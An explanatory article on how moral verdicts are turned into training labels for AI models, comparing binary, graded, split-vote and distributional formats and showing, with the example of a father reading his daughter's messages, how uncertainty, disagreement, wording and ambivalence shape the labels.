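# Graded and Binary Moral Verdicts as Training Data for AI Models

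## Moral verdicts as training data

A moral verdict is one person's answer to whether an act is morally acceptable, or to which of several acts is right. AI developers collect thousands of these verdicts, train models to predict or follow them, and test finished models against them. Someone must first decide whether people will answer with a yes or no, a number on a scale, a statement of how sure they are, or a vote divided between answers. That choice determines how much of each person's doubt, and how much of the disagreement between people, reaches the model.

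### From a question to a label

Usually, a researcher writes a question, several people answer it, the researcher turns their answers into a label, and a training program fits a model to the label. The people who answer are called annotators, whether they are paid crowd workers, specialists or visitors to an internet forum.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. For the short scenarios about everyday morality, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. The model reads a scenario and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted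 that way.

During fitting, the model reads a scenario and gives a probability to each answer, say 70% to "wrong" and 30% to "not wrong". The training program compares these probabilities with the label, adjusts the model's internal settings slightly so that the probabilities move closer to the label, and goes on to the next example. The model can't learn from the label any information that the label leaves out.

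A hard label puts all its weight on one answer, while a soft label spreads its weight over several. The weights in a soft label can come from any source. If they are the shares of people who gave each answer, the soft label is a distributional label. A majority label is a hard label that keeps only the most common answer.

*Scruples* (2020) illustrates the difference. It is a dataset of 32,766 anecdotes from online forums where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one anecdote, a smoker walks down a flight of stairs to avoid a disabled homeless man who is asking for cigarettes. Of the eleven readers who judged the story, seven sided with the smoker. The distributional label is therefore about 64% "right" and 36% "wrong", while the majority label is "right" and leaves out the four dissenting judgments. The distributional label is still a rough measure, because the median anecdote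 in *Scruples* has only eight judgments, so one reader changing their mind would move the share by 12.5 percentage points.

### Doubt within a person and disagreement between people

A soft label of 60/40 can reflect either uncertainty or disagreement. Suppose a father fears that someone is grooming his daughter, and he secretly reads her messages to find out. Two groups of ten people judge whether this was acceptable. In group A, all ten are 60% sure that it was. In group B, six are certain that it was and four are certain that it was not.

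Group A shows within-person uncertainty, which is one person's doubt about the right verdict, but no disagreement between its members. Group B, whose members have no doubt, shows between-person disagreement, in which people hold different verdicts, however sure each of them is.

If both groups answer yes or no, group A votes 10–0, because everyone in it leans towards yes, and group B votes 6–4. The count represents group B accurately, but it makes the ten hesitant people in group A look convinced. In a split vote, also known as a fractional vote, each person instead divides 100 points between "acceptable" and "wrong". Every member of group A gives "acceptable" 60 points, so the average is 60. In group B, six people give it 100 points and four give it none, so the average is also (6 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 60. The average reflects the doubt in group A, but it doesn't distinguish that doubt from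 the firm division in group B.

| What the developer keeps | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | acceptable | acceptable |
| Shares of yes and no | 100/0 | 60/40 |
| Average of the split votes | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| All ten split votes | ten of 60/40 | six of 100/0, four of 0/100 |

The split votes preserve the difference between the groups until someone averages them. A formula can separate the two kinds of spread as long as the individual votes are kept. The majority label is the worst of the four because it makes both groups look like ten people who are certain and agree with each other. Filtering by agreement doesn't help either. A filter like the one for ETHICS would keep the father's case if group A voted on it (10–0) and would probably drop it if group B did (6–4), even though group A is the one in which nobody is sure.

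A single label can hide both disagreement among annotators and annotators' doubt about their own answers. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks, standard tests for AI models that give each question one official answer. Participants answered by placing a slider between 0 and 100, then rated their confidence separately. On the questions about moral permissibility, their answers matched the official one in 72% of trials, and they often reported low confidence.

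The same researchers point to "The Dress", a photograph that became famous because some people saw a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one. As with group B, averaging everyone's reports suggests great uncertainty, even though each viewer is quite adamant about the colours.

A middling answer need not express doubt. Across the nine benchmarks, Ying and colleagues found that people often put the slider somewhere in the middle and reported high confidence in that answer. Someone who does this may be sure that the father's act was somewhat wrong, or may be ambivalent, holding strong reasons or feelings on both sides at once, possibly even after reaching a verdict. Answers can also vary because of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the right label to be from how consistently they express that belief. An annotator who misreads the father's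 story or clicks the wrong button widens the spread of answers without disagreeing with anyone.

### The single "gold" label and its critics

Although a single label discards much of the information in people's judgments, most annotation projects have assumed that every item has one right answer, even as the people doing the labeling changed. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest approach as having one expert label everything. This worked for small datasets, but the labels depended on one person's skill and biases. Most large projects therefore hired several experts, collected two or three annotations per item, and then adjudicated to produce one answer, called the gold label. Experts are expensive, so as datasets grew, many researchers turned to crowds of mostly untrained workers. They combined the workers' answers by majority vote or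 with statistical methods that estimate the true label from noisy answers.

Assuming one correct label is harmless for many questions. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) accepts that majority voting makes sense where people largely agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird. A single label also makes scoring simple, because a model's answer either matches it or doesn't.

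Projects that used gold labels judged their data by inter-annotator agreement, roughly the chance that two annotators give the same answer, corrected for coincidence. Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked this practice in *Truth Is a Lie*. Researchers took low agreement as a sign of a badly defined task or badly trained annotators, and responded with longer guidelines. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, the longer guidelines removed disagreement but did not improve the data, because they pushed annotators into choices they might not think valid.

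Aroyo and Welty's evidence came from medical sentences. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, every annotator marked a treatment relation. Annotators disagreed about a second sentence, which said that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus while antibiotics were in short supply. Their disagreement was informative because the second sentence is unclear about what antibiotics do to typhus. Aroyo and Welty also found that the pattern of answers settled only at about 15 annotators per sentence. Standard practice at the time was to show most examples, often more than 90%, to a single annotator.

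Others found similar splits in tasks that seem objective, such as deciding whether a word is an adjective or a noun. Sometimes the annotators agreed with each other but not with the gold label. Uma and colleagues reproduce a photograph whose gold label is "street", although all of its annotators chose "inside city".

Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation", preferring "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. The term excludes slips of attention but covers both an annotator's uncertainty and genuine disagreement. It therefore applies to both group A and group B, and a developer who wants to "preserve label variation" still has to decide which of the two to preserve. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) takes the idea furthest, arguing that where experts persistently disagree, the spread of their answers is itself the ground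 truth. That conclusion seems hasty for moral questions, because a 60/40 split is good evidence of what people think about the father but doesn't show which of them is right.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) cite an analysis of two preference datasets, in which annotators compare a model's responses. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Major public preference datasets still either use one annotator per example or reduce several annotators' judgments to a single consensus label. Xu and colleagues want developers to treat variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values. Researchers on pluralistic alignment share this aim.

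Some of the apparent consensus may come from how annotators are paid. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, reports that crowd workers often say requesters frown on subjective answers and that they can lose their pay for departing from the instructions. A worker who expects the majority to approve of the father then has a financial reason to approve too, and if the worker withholds a different opinion, neither a binary nor a graded label can recover it.

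### What existing moral datasets ask

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets. It sorts them by ethical theory and source rather than by answer format, but its examples give a good idea of the common formats. A few early decisions have had so much influence because 27 of the 45 datasets are related by descent to others on its list, and the great majority of those 27 go back to ETHICS, *Scruples* or Social-Chem-101.

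ETHICS consists mostly of binary verdicts. An excuse is reasonable or unreasonable, a character trait fits a scenario or does not, an act is wrong or not wrong. One part instead compares two situations by how pleasant they are. Hendrycks and colleagues left out ambiguous dilemmas and divisive topics such as mercy killing because they wanted to test whether models can predict widely shared moral judgments. The design suits that purpose, but it becomes a problem when later researchers reuse the data as a general measure of moral judgment, since the hard cases are missing.

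*Scruples* keeps the vote counts. In an example from Clausen and colleagues, a case about a smoker on the stairs has both a vote of 7 to 4 and the binary label "right". A second part of the dataset records which of two actions people prefer. Social-Chem-101 records judgments in words, such as "It's wrong" for making fun of a partner's eating habits.

Some newer work keeps more information about the verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected 22,451 dilemmas from a forum of the same kind and kept the full distribution of commenters' two-way verdicts. It gave each dilemma a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity) and treated the score as a measure of moral clarity. On the father's case, Group B would score 0.6 and Group A would score 1.0, the maximum clarity, even though its ten people were in doubt.

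Researchers also ask annotators graded questions, but they sometimes reduce the answers to a single number. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators rated the moral acceptability of actions from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the mean rating and the rankings based on it. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three people rated moral intensity on five levels, and the researchers took the median. A mean or median can hide disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean and median as three ratings of 3.

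Averaging can also cancel out opposed answers. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reused a dataset in which three workers had judged how chatbot responses relate to moral rules. It coded agreement with a rule that involves a given moral value as +1, disagreement as −1, and no connection as 0, and treated the cancelling of conflicting annotations as a gain in fidelity. That is right if the conflict is noise, but it also means that a response coded +1, −1 and 0 gets the same score, 0, as one for which all three workers thought the value irrelevant.

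*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses the majority label more carefully. Three annotators judged each item, and the researchers used the majority answer for comparison but expressly declined to treat it as moral truth. They also kept the spread of reasons the annotators chose. Two people may both approve of the father, one because he is responsible for his daughter's safety and the other because children have no claim to privacy, and a label of any kind would not record that difference.

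A developer who wants verdicts on the father's case has these formats to choose from:

- A forced choice offers "acceptable" and "wrong", with no way to decline, tie or qualify.
- A third option adds an answer such as "unsure" or "neither" for people who do not want to pick a side.
- A compromise option describes another course of action, for example that the father tells his daughter before he reads anything.
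- A rating scale is an ordered set of answers, or a slider, running from one extreme such as "completely wrong" to the other.
- A confidence rating is a second answer, in which people say how sure they are of the verdict they have just given.
- A split vote lets one person divide points between the answers, for example 60 to "acceptable" and 40 to "wrong".
- A pairwise comparison shows two pieces of advice to the father and asks which is better, and developers use such choices to train a reward model, which scores responses and so steers the training of another model.

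## Deciding what the answer should measure

Before choosing a format, a developer has to decide what the answer should measure. Suppose an annotator reads about the father who secretly read his daughter's messages, gets a slider from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 100 ("completely wrong"), and leaves it at 50. That 50 could mean at least eight things.

### Eight meanings of a middling answer

- Mild wrongness: the annotator is sure that the father did wrong, but only a little. He owes his daughter an apology and not much more.
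- Doubt about whether the act is wrong: the annotator thinks that it either was or wasn't, and can't tell which. This is the within-person uncertainty of group A.
- Ambivalence: the daughter's safety and her privacy both weigh heavily with the annotator.
- Indifference: the annotator thinks that reading the messages and leaving them alone were equally good, and would let a coin decide.
- Incomparability: the annotator thinks that neither course was better, but doesn't think they were equally good either, because safety and trust have no common measure.
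- Missing facts: "it depends" on whether the daughter is 9 or 17, and on what the father had noticed before he picked up her phone.
- No opinion: the annotator has never thought about parents and phones, and has not formed a view now.
- A forecast of what others would say: the annotator expects about half of all people to object, and reports that instead of a personal verdict.

One person can be in several of these states at once, but each calls for different treatment. Turning the 50 into a soft label with half its weight on "wrong" suits the doubtful annotator but misrepresents the one who is sure the act is mildly wrong, whose label should put nearly all its weight on "wrong". Missing facts are a reason to rewrite the scenario, and an answer from someone with no opinion probably shouldn't become a label at all.

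Labeling a scale's midpoint doesn't fully settle what answers near it mean. In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya had people judge acts on 100-point sliders. In some experiments the midpoint was labeled "neither permissible nor impermissible", which suggests indifference. In others it was labeled "Unsure / Not a clear case", which suggests doubt or missing facts. The researchers found similar patterns under both labels and inferred that people treated the midpoint as indifference in both cases. Similar averages are weak evidence for that, because an average near 50 can also come from half the people answering 20 and the other half 80.

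A follow-up question does more. The ones below are proposals, not validated survey items, and each separates two states that a slider confuses.

| Easily confused | Follow-up question | How the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mild wrongness and doubt | How sure are you that the father did anything wrong? | Sure: mild wrongness. Unsure: doubt. |
| Doubt and ambivalence | If you knew for certain which verdict was right, would you still feel torn? | No: doubt. Yes: ambivalence. |
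| Ambivalence and indifference | How strong are the reasons for reading the messages? How strong are the reasons against? | Both strong: ambivalence. Both weak: indifference. |
| Doubt and missing facts | Is there a fact about this family that would settle it for you? | Names a fact: missing facts. Can't think of one: doubt. |
| Doubt and incomparability | Is one of the two courses better, even if you can't tell which? | Yes: doubt. No: incomparability. |
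| Indifference and no opinion | Have you weighed the two courses against each other? | Yes, and they came out level: indifference. No: no opinion. |
| A forecast and the annotator's own view | How many people in 100 would call this wrong? What do you think yourself? | The two answers can differ. |

Researchers turn the separate ratings of reasons for and against into a measure of ambivalence with formulas that combine the two numbers.

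People's own moral verdicts can differ from their forecasts of society's verdicts. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some people whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The study examined psychopathy, a personality trait marked by callousness and lack of remorse. On one measure, a general preference for inaction, people high and low in psychopathy seemed to understand society's conventions similarly but differed in their personal standards. A developer who asked only about society would have missed that difference.

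### The small-improvement test

Most rows of the table omit the distinction between indifference and incomparability because drawing it takes more than one question. Someone in either state will say that neither option is better. Philosophers of value tell the two states apart by slightly improving one of the options.

Suppose an annotator compares two courses of action. In the first, a father reads all of his daughter's messages. In the second, he tells her about his fears and reads nothing. The annotator says that neither is better. Now suppose the first course changes slightly, so that the father reads only the messages from the person he suspects. The annotator agrees that this is better than reading everything. Is it also better than talking to her?

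If the two original courses were exactly equal, improving one would make it better than the other, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. So if the annotator still can't rank the improved course above the conversation, the original courses were not exactly equal.

The test rules out equality, but it doesn't prove incomparability. An annotator who believes that one course is better, without knowing which, will also fail to choose after an improvement too small to overcome the doubt. Some philosophers instead explain such cases by vagueness. On their view, "better" may have no sharp boundary, so it is unsettled whether one course is better than the other. The question in the table about doubt and incomparability helps with the objection about doubt but not much with the one about vagueness. The test also depends on the annotator noticing the improvement and accepting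 it as one. Someone who thinks that reading any message destroys the daughter's trust may see no improvement in reading fewer.

The result matters for training because many systems give each option a single score. If an annotator is evenly split between the conversation and each version of reading the messages, all three options get the same score, even though the annotator has said that one version of reading is better than the other.

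### How wrong, and how sure

Mild wrongness and doubt are probably the most important pair to separate, because how wrong an act is differs from how strongly the person judging it believes it is wrong.

Two annotators rate how wrong the father's act is on a scale from 0 to 10. One is certain that it rates a 3. The other thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a grave betrayal, rating 10, and a 70% chance that it is not wrong at all. The second annotator's average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so both may put the slider in the same place. But if a model is advising the father, the first view supports telling him that he would be committing a small wrong, while the second supports warning him that he might be committing a large one and that the question deserves more thought.

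People dispute whether wrongness comes in degrees, though everyone can agree that beliefs do. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, argues that rightness and wrongness vary on a continuous scale. "Wronger" is not an everyday English word, but people readily say that reading one message would be less wrong than reading them all and posting them online.

One argument for degrees starts from consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. For a consequentialist, whether an act is right or wrong depends on how much good it does compared with the alternatives, which is a matter of degree. Norcross (2006) concludes that consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms of degree. On that view, a yes-or-no question about the father is a poor question.

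In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson makes the wrongness of an act depend on how much worse its consequences are than those of the alternatives, and also on how hard the better alternatives would have been. If the father could have protected his daughter just as well by talking to her, without the damage to her trust, then reading her messages was more wrong if that talk would have been easy than if she had refused to speak to him for months.

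The case against degrees is that an act either breaks a moral requirement or doesn't, much as a person either keeps a promise or breaks it. Some broken promises matter more than others, but none is only partly broken. On this view, only the seriousness of the wrong or the blame the person deserves varies. The consequentialist arguments give little reason to abandon this view to someone who thinks the father violated his daughter's right to privacy. Norcross addresses the argument only to people already attracted to consequentialism.

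On a more radical view, some acts are partly right and partly wrong. Defenders of a strict yes or no can accept that some wrongs are more serious than others, but they can't accept that an act is only partly wrong. If the radical view is correct, an annotator who confidently puts the father at 50 may be exactly right.

A developer doesn't have to settle the dispute, since all sides can make sense of a question about seriousness. The developer need only ask annotators whether the act was wrong, how sure they are, and, if it was wrong, how serious the wrong was.

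*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* comes fairly close to this design. Its annotators gave 229 short descriptions of acts intensity levels from −2, for extreme harm or grave crimes, to +2, for exceptional virtue. Punching a friend in an argument was an example of −1, and returning a lost wallet with the cash inside was an example of +1. The middle level was for everyday behaviour with no clear moral weight, such as drinking orange juice in a gym. Each annotator also answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether the case was ambiguous.

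At least one annotator flagged 33 of the 229 acts as ambiguous in intensity. The flagged acts seem to have been harder to judge. A language model's earlier labels matched the annotators' median on 23 of the 33 flagged acts (70%), compared with 184 of the 196 unflagged ones (94%). Without the separate question about ambiguity, a hesitant −1 would have looked the same as a confident one.

The flag still merged two of the eight meanings, since annotators could use it when the description left out information or when they were unsure between adjacent levels. It also left no obvious place for ambivalence. An annotator who saw the father's act as both a small good (+1) and an ordinary wrong (−1) would be choosing between levels that aren't adjacent, and the 0 between them would mean that the act was morally trivial.

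### "Wrong", "acceptable" and "would you"

The words in the question can also change people's answers. A forced choice between "acceptable" and "wrong" makes sense only if the two words are opposites, and many people don't use them that way. In four experiments with 1,438 participants, Murray and colleagues asked about acts such as refusing to change seats on a plane so that newlyweds can sit together, or mowing the lawn early on a Sunday while the neighbours are asleep. On average, participants rated such acts as both wrong and permissible.

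People's belief that someone had a right to act predicted how permissible they found the act but not how wrong they found it, while their views about character predicted wrongness but not permissibility. Someone could therefore think that the father was within his rights as a parent and that snooping was still a shabby thing to do. On a scale from "acceptable" to "wrong", that person would agree with both ends and may choose the midpoint for that reason alone. The same split did not appear in the experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must harm one person to save several, so it may be limited to cases where people think someone has a right to act badly.

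The word "appropriate" is no clearer. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* points out that an act can be forbidden, permissible or required, and that asking whether it is appropriate doesn't establish which of the three a person is affirming. One annotator might say yes because the father was allowed to read the messages, and another because he had a duty to.

It is less certain how much such differences matter in practice. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) cites a comparison of four words in which people judged acts more severely when the question contained "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contained "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Murray and colleagues note that the researchers who made that comparison considered the influence of wording negligible. But a change of word may shift the average only slightly across a mixed set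 of scenarios and still matter for cases like the father's, where judgments about rights and character differ.

Asking people what they would do changes the task more. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students dilemmas about sacrificing one or very few people for the good of more. After each, the students answered yes or no to "Is it acceptable to…?" and then to "Would you…?". On average, they accepted the sacrifice 43% of the time but said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so some were evidently willing to do what they had just called unacceptable. On control dilemmas without moral content, they gave sensible answers to each question 89% of the time.

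The gap reversed when the victim was close family. For a parent, child or sibling, participants judged the sacrifice acceptable in 38% of answers and said they would carry it out in 30%. For strangers, the figures were 50% and 58%. A developer therefore can't convert one kind of answer into the other by adding a fixed correction. Asking "Would you read your daughter's messages?" may lead annotators to think of their own children, whereas asking whether the father's act was acceptable leaves them as onlookers.

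*Simulating Moral Actions*, a study of virtual dilemmas, is a weak counterexample. Among participants who only judged the dilemmas, it found no significant difference between answers about what was acceptable and answers about what they would do. But the study had only about 40 participants across two groups, so it could easily have missed a gap of eight percentage points. Participants in the other group, who acted out their choice in a simulation, sacrificed the one person more often than the first group called doing so acceptable.

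Even a reliable gap would need interpreting, because a yes in a typical sacrificial dilemma can reflect concern for the greater good, weak concern about breaking moral norms, or a general readiness to act, as Gawronski and Ng explain. The percentage of yes answers mixes all three. Separating them requires several versions of each dilemma, including some in which the norm requires action and some in which acting would do more harm than good.

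The simplest way for a developer to get both judgments and decisions is to ask for both. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* used the questions "How appropriate is it for you to…?" and "Would you…?", each with a six-point scale. The even number of points left no neutral answer, which encouraged people to take a stance. But the meaning of a 3 or a 4 is still unclear, because people in any of the eight states above have to choose some point on the scale.

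### When people doubt the facts

People may also be answering about a different situation from the one the researcher described. Moral dilemmas usually stipulate the outcome, such as that one person will die and five will survive if you divert the train. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) tested whether people believe these stipulations.

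In their first study, 84 people read 18 dilemmas, chose the morally better option in each, and estimated how likely the outcomes were. Although the dilemmas used the word "will", only 13.6% of estimates gave the five a 100% chance of surviving if the one person died. People were more often certain of the harm, with 37.8% of estimates giving the one person a 100% chance of dying. The odds that people endorsed the killing were about 2.5 times as high when their estimate of the chance that the five would die without the killing was one standard deviation higher.

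Participants might have chosen first and then adjusted their estimates to justify the choice. To check, the researchers repeated four dilemmas with a clearly better third option added, so that participants had no need to defend either of the original two. The estimates did not change significantly.

The second study gave 272 people the same dilemmas, but some read that an outcome "will" happen and others that it had a "100% chance" of happening. In all seven dilemmas for which Shou and colleagues list results, the share of people who endorsed the killing was 4 to 14 percentage points higher with the "100% chance" wording. In the burning-building dilemma, 67% endorsed it with that wording and 53% with "will". The researchers acknowledge that the numbers may also have made people think in a more calculating way, so greater certainty may not explain the whole difference. Certainty also did not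 produce agreement, since many people still refused to push a man off a footbridge when the text guaranteed that this would save five others.

The father's case leaves much more unspecified than these dilemmas do, because we know only that he fears someone is grooming his daughter. Suppose two annotators both think that a parent may read a child's messages only when the danger is probable. One assumes a 90% chance that the groomer exists, and the other assumes 5%. They will give opposite verdicts even though they agree about the ethics, and a distributional label will record their difference as moral disagreement.

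Shou and colleagues recommend stating probabilities as numbers, or at least adding a number to the words, and asking people how likely they think the outcomes are, so that the analysis can account for their estimates. Christensen and colleagues suggest telling participants at the start to judge the proposed solution given the information available, so that they don't spend effort inventing alternatives. They also removed promises that nobody would find out, because such promises can lead people to confuse moral judgment with the risk of punishment. Loaded verbs also sway people, who lean towards inaction when a dilemma emphasises "kill" and towards action when it emphasises "save". "Spied on" and "checked" could have a comparable effect in the father's case.

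### Writing the question

1. Write down in one sentence what the label should represent, such as "the annotator's own view of whether the father's act was wrong". If the sentence contains "and", write two questions.
2. Describe the act, the alternatives and the facts that people would otherwise ask about. Here that means the daughter's age, the father's evidence, and whether he could have talked to her first.
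3. Give probabilities as numbers where the verdict depends on them, and ask annotators how likely they think the outcomes are.
4. Use one moral word together with its plain negation, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", and keep the same wording for every scenario.
5. Ask separately how serious the wrong was and how sure the annotator is.
6. If the scale has a midpoint, say what it means, and give anyone who chooses it the follow-up question that separates the two meanings most likely for that scenario. Whether to add an explicit "unsure" or "neither" is a separate choice.
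7. Try the question on a small group and have them explain their answers in their own words. If two people give the same number for different reasons, and the difference would change the label, revise the question before collecting more answers.

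## How ambivalent and how stable moral opinions are

Someone whose opinion is mixed or changes from week to week won't give a clear, stable verdict, even when the question is well written. Abortion is the best-documented example of mixed moral opinion, because US pollsters have asked about it for decades and some of their surveys let people agree with both sides.

### Mixed opinions about abortion

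In January 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 8,512 adults how well various statements described their views. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that 52% said the statement that the decision to have an abortion "should belong solely to the pregnant woman" described their views extremely or very well. For the statement that "human life begins at conception, so an embryo is a person with rights", the figure was 39%. A third said that both statements described their views at least somewhat well. If Pew had made people choose between the two, everyone in that third would have appeared to support only one side.

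The share has hardly changed in four years. It was one in three in Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022), where the statement said "fetus" instead of "embryo", and 32% when Pew Research Center (2024) asked again. But the share includes people who said a statement described their views just "somewhat well". In 2022 only 12% of adults said that both statements described their views extremely or very well. The statements also don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can believe both that an embryo has rights and that only the pregnant woman should weigh them against her own.

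The 2022 survey asked about morality separately from law. It found that 7% of adults called abortion morally acceptable in all cases, 24% acceptable in most cases, 33% wrong in most cases, and 13% wrong in all cases. About a fifth didn't consider it a moral issue. A yes-or-no question about whether abortion is wrong would force the 57% who answered "most cases" to leave out their exceptions. The survey also found that 48% thought abortion was morally wrong in some situations but should still be legal in them, so a developer can't infer a moral verdict from an opinion about the law.

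Some surveys offer "it depends" as an answer. In 2018 the General Social Survey asked US adults whether, leaving the law aside, they were morally opposed to abortion, not opposed, or would say "it depends". 44% said it depends, 29% were opposed and 28% were not. Bruce (2020), in *How Americans Understand Abortion*, asked 217 people in six states the same question during interviews that averaged 75 minutes. The answers were similar, with 38% saying it depends, about a third opposed and 29% not opposed.

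Some of these people may have seemed ambivalent only because the question left out facts they needed. According to Good Authority's *The deep complexity of public opinion about abortion* (2026), support for abortion varies with the stage of pregnancy and the reason for the abortion, and the question mentions neither.

Bruce's interviews also contain real conflict. Many people gave a quick answer to a survey-style question and later said it wasn't how they felt. One interviewee, Lydia, first called herself "pro-choice", then "both", then "neither". She was morally opposed to abortion but thought it should be legal under any circumstances. Bruce concludes that surveys underestimate ambivalence. The interviews may overestimate it somewhat, because most of these people had never talked about abortion in depth, and an hour of questions can raise new doubts. Bruce's later book *Our Lives* draws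 on nearly 300 interviews from before and after the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, and describes the same ambivalence, doubt and contradiction.

### Measuring ambivalence

A single scale would hide ambivalence. In Priester and Petty's (1996) example, Hamlet might rate suicide as neutral while being badly torn about it.

Psychologists therefore ask for two ratings. An annotator judging the father who read his daughter's messages would first consider only what speaks for the act, and rate its strength from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong). The annotator would then do the same for what speaks against it. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, a common formula for ambivalence, known as the Griffin formula, is:

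ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part, (P + N)/2, is the average of the two ratings, and the second, |P − N|, is the gap between them. The score is high only when both ratings are strong and close together.

| Ratings | Position on a two-ended scale (P − N) | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|
| P = 4, N = 4 | 0 | (4 + 4)/2 − 0 = 4 |
| P = 1, N = 1 | 0 | (1 + 1)/2 − 0 = 1 |
| P = 4, N = 0 | +4 | (4 + 0)/2 − 4 = −2 |
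| P = 4, N = 2 | +2 | (4 + 2)/2 − 2 = 1 |

On a scale from "completely wrong" to "completely acceptable", the annotators with ratings of (4, 4) and (1, 1) would both choose the midpoint, though the first sees strong reasons on both sides and the second sees hardly any. The formula gives these two annotators different scores, and gives the one-sided annotator, with ratings of (4, 0), a negative score.

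However, the formula also creates a tie of its own. The annotator with (4, 2) gets the same score as the one with (1, 1), despite having stronger reasons on both sides. Using only the weaker rating avoids this tie, giving scores of 2 and 1, as does multiplying the two ratings, which gives 8 and 1. It's safest to store both ratings, because a developer can then calculate a different score later. The method has also been used outside the laboratory. *Sometimes You Feel Like a Nut, Sometimes You Don't* (Craig, Kane and Martinez, 2002) introduced a survey measure of people's ambivalence about abortion.

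Asking people how torn they feel is simpler, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the two ratings. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Cavazza, Pillaud and Butera, 2019) distinguishes "felt" ambivalence, which researchers measure directly, from "potential" ambivalence, which they measure indirectly, as with the two ratings. An annotator who gives the father (4, 4) may not feel torn, perhaps because the two sets of reasons have never come to mind together. People may also present themselves as ambivalent on a controversial issue to avoid rejection or make a good impression. The two ratings are more useful for a model that should explain both sides of a case, while the question about feeling torn is more relevant for one that should recognise when a decision is painful.

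Evidence is mixed on whether ambivalent people change their answers more often. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, a study of registered voters in Florida, found that the link between ambivalence and the stability of abortion opinions depended on how certain the voters were. A developer has to ask the same person for a verdict more than once to find out whether it is stable.

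### Why the same person gives different answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely matched. He thought many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and mentions two motives for giving them, wanting to cooperate and not wanting to look ignorant.

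In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead that people usually hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind when asked. A news story, an earlier question or a single word can change which considerations come to mind.

Suppose an annotator has ten considerations about the father, six in his favour and four against, and bases each answer on one picked at random. The annotator will say "acceptable" 60% of the time and will give the same answer on two separate days 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Someone with no opinion who guesses each time will match 50% of the time, so a single repeat hardly distinguishes the two people. If nine of the ten considerations favour the father, the annotator's answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

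When an annotator sees reasons on both sides, a soft label of 60/40 describes a real balance of those reasons, and asking more often would measure it more accurately. If the annotator is guessing, more answers would only measure the guessing more accurately. Separate ratings of the reasons for and against can help distinguish the two cases, since someone with no opinion should rate both low.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training with a reward model. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four types:

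- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it carries some information but may not last.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may still be only partly formed.

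To see how often answers change, researchers searched two datasets for very similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt and response were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

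The 44 cases are ones in which the ratings had already diverged, so these figures don't mean that most human feedback is empty. The researchers classified the cases partly by content, so greetings ended up as non-attitudes, as one would expect, and greetings aren't moral questions.

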